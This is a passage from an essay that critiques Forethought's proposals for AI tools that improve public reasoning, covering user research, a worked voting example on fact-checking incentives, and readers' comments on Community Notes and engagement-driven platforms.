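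Being short of time is a much weaker reason not to watch users. If a team has three years and each attempt at a tool takes one year, a month spent with possible users before the first attempt would use about 3 per cent of the time, while a failed attempt would use a third. Arbital's developers already had some evidence of low interest when they decided to keep building. A team with less time has more reason to look for such evidence early and act on it.

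### Can incentives change without skilled users?

Forethought can also reply that most people don't need to use its tools, let alone use them well. Politicians and companies only have to expect that somebody will catch their false claims, so a fact-checker can protect people who have never heard of it. This is the best answer to the history of low adoption, because none of the earlier tools worked this way. NLS, for example, could not help an office that refused to learn it.

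In an invented election with 100,000 voters, a candidate can win 2,000 votes by exaggerating. If 1 per cent of voters see the exaggeration flagged and a fifth of them stop supporting the candidate, the candidate loses 200 votes and still gains 1,800 overall. At that rate, 10 per cent of voters would have to see the flag to cancel the gain. But a single reporter might use the tool and write a story that 40,000 people read. If one reader in 20 stopped supporting the candidate, the candidate would lose 2,000 votes, so one skilled user with an audience would have as much effect as 10,000 ordinary users.

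The calculation also depends on how many voters object to exaggeration. If only one reader in 100 turned against the candidate, the candidate would lose 400 votes and would still gain by exaggerating again. Exposure would then have the least effect in the kind of dishonest society that Forethought most wants to change. Incentives can probably change without many skilled users, but only if a fairly large public punishes dishonesty, and software alone may not produce such a public.

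Reporters and fact-checking organisations already expose false claims, so researchers could study the practice directly. Forethought suggests looking at what limits the use of existing political fact-checking sites and whether cheap AI labour could help. Few of its other suggestions would teach researchers as much for so little money. AI could probably help if the sites are too slow or cover too few claims, but more verdicts won't do much if people have seen the existing ones and don't care.

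### Are the sketches too early, or too narrow?

The defence that these proposals are only sketches is partly right. Readers don't expect a sketch to include a year's observation of users, and Goldhaber and Sourbut have promised to write more about distribution. It would be unfair to treat the first essay in a series as the whole plan.

Still, each of Forethought's sketches lists possible starting points, and people who follow a list will spend their first months on its items. The lists mention prototypes, benchmarks, partnerships and market research. They could as easily include finding three people who stopped using a similar tool and asking them why. Market research is the closest item to this, but people are often poor judges of whether they would use something they have never tried.

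Another objection in the comments on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* is that the phrase "AI for epistemics" commits too early to "a particular tool for the job". The commenter preferred broader descriptions, such as technology for thinking and coordination, or good civic infrastructure. The commenter wrote that Community Notes, probably the most successful recent example, ran on a fairly simple algorithm, not the kind of AI the phrase brings to mind. The post's author strongly agreed that much of the work would probably not involve language models, and also suspected that people might need some direct influence and power, not just help with reasoning.

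This criticism matters most when a team is choosing what to build. A team that starts with a language model will ask what the model can do for a legislative committee. If it started with the committee instead, it might find that members get the briefing at midnight before a morning vote, and that moving the deadline would help more than a better summary. Goldhaber and Sourbut would answer that people have had decades to try solutions without AI, while the technology for the ones they propose is only now becoming available. That is a good reason to retry projects that failed because the work was too tedious, but not those that failed because nobody wanted the result.

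Another commenter on the post compared language models with the internet. The commenter thought that someone who heard about both in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more for coordination and sensible decisions, but in practice it made some things better and others worse. Another, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative and said it began to decline after companies started to measure engagement and Facebook learned that anger increased engagement.

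These are personal recollections, but they point to a danger that the older tools for thought didn't face. NLS and gIBIS never had the millions of users that would have made it profitable to change their purpose. A rhetoric highlighter built into a social network would have millions of users from the first day, and its owner would soon see which flags made people stay longer and which made them leave.
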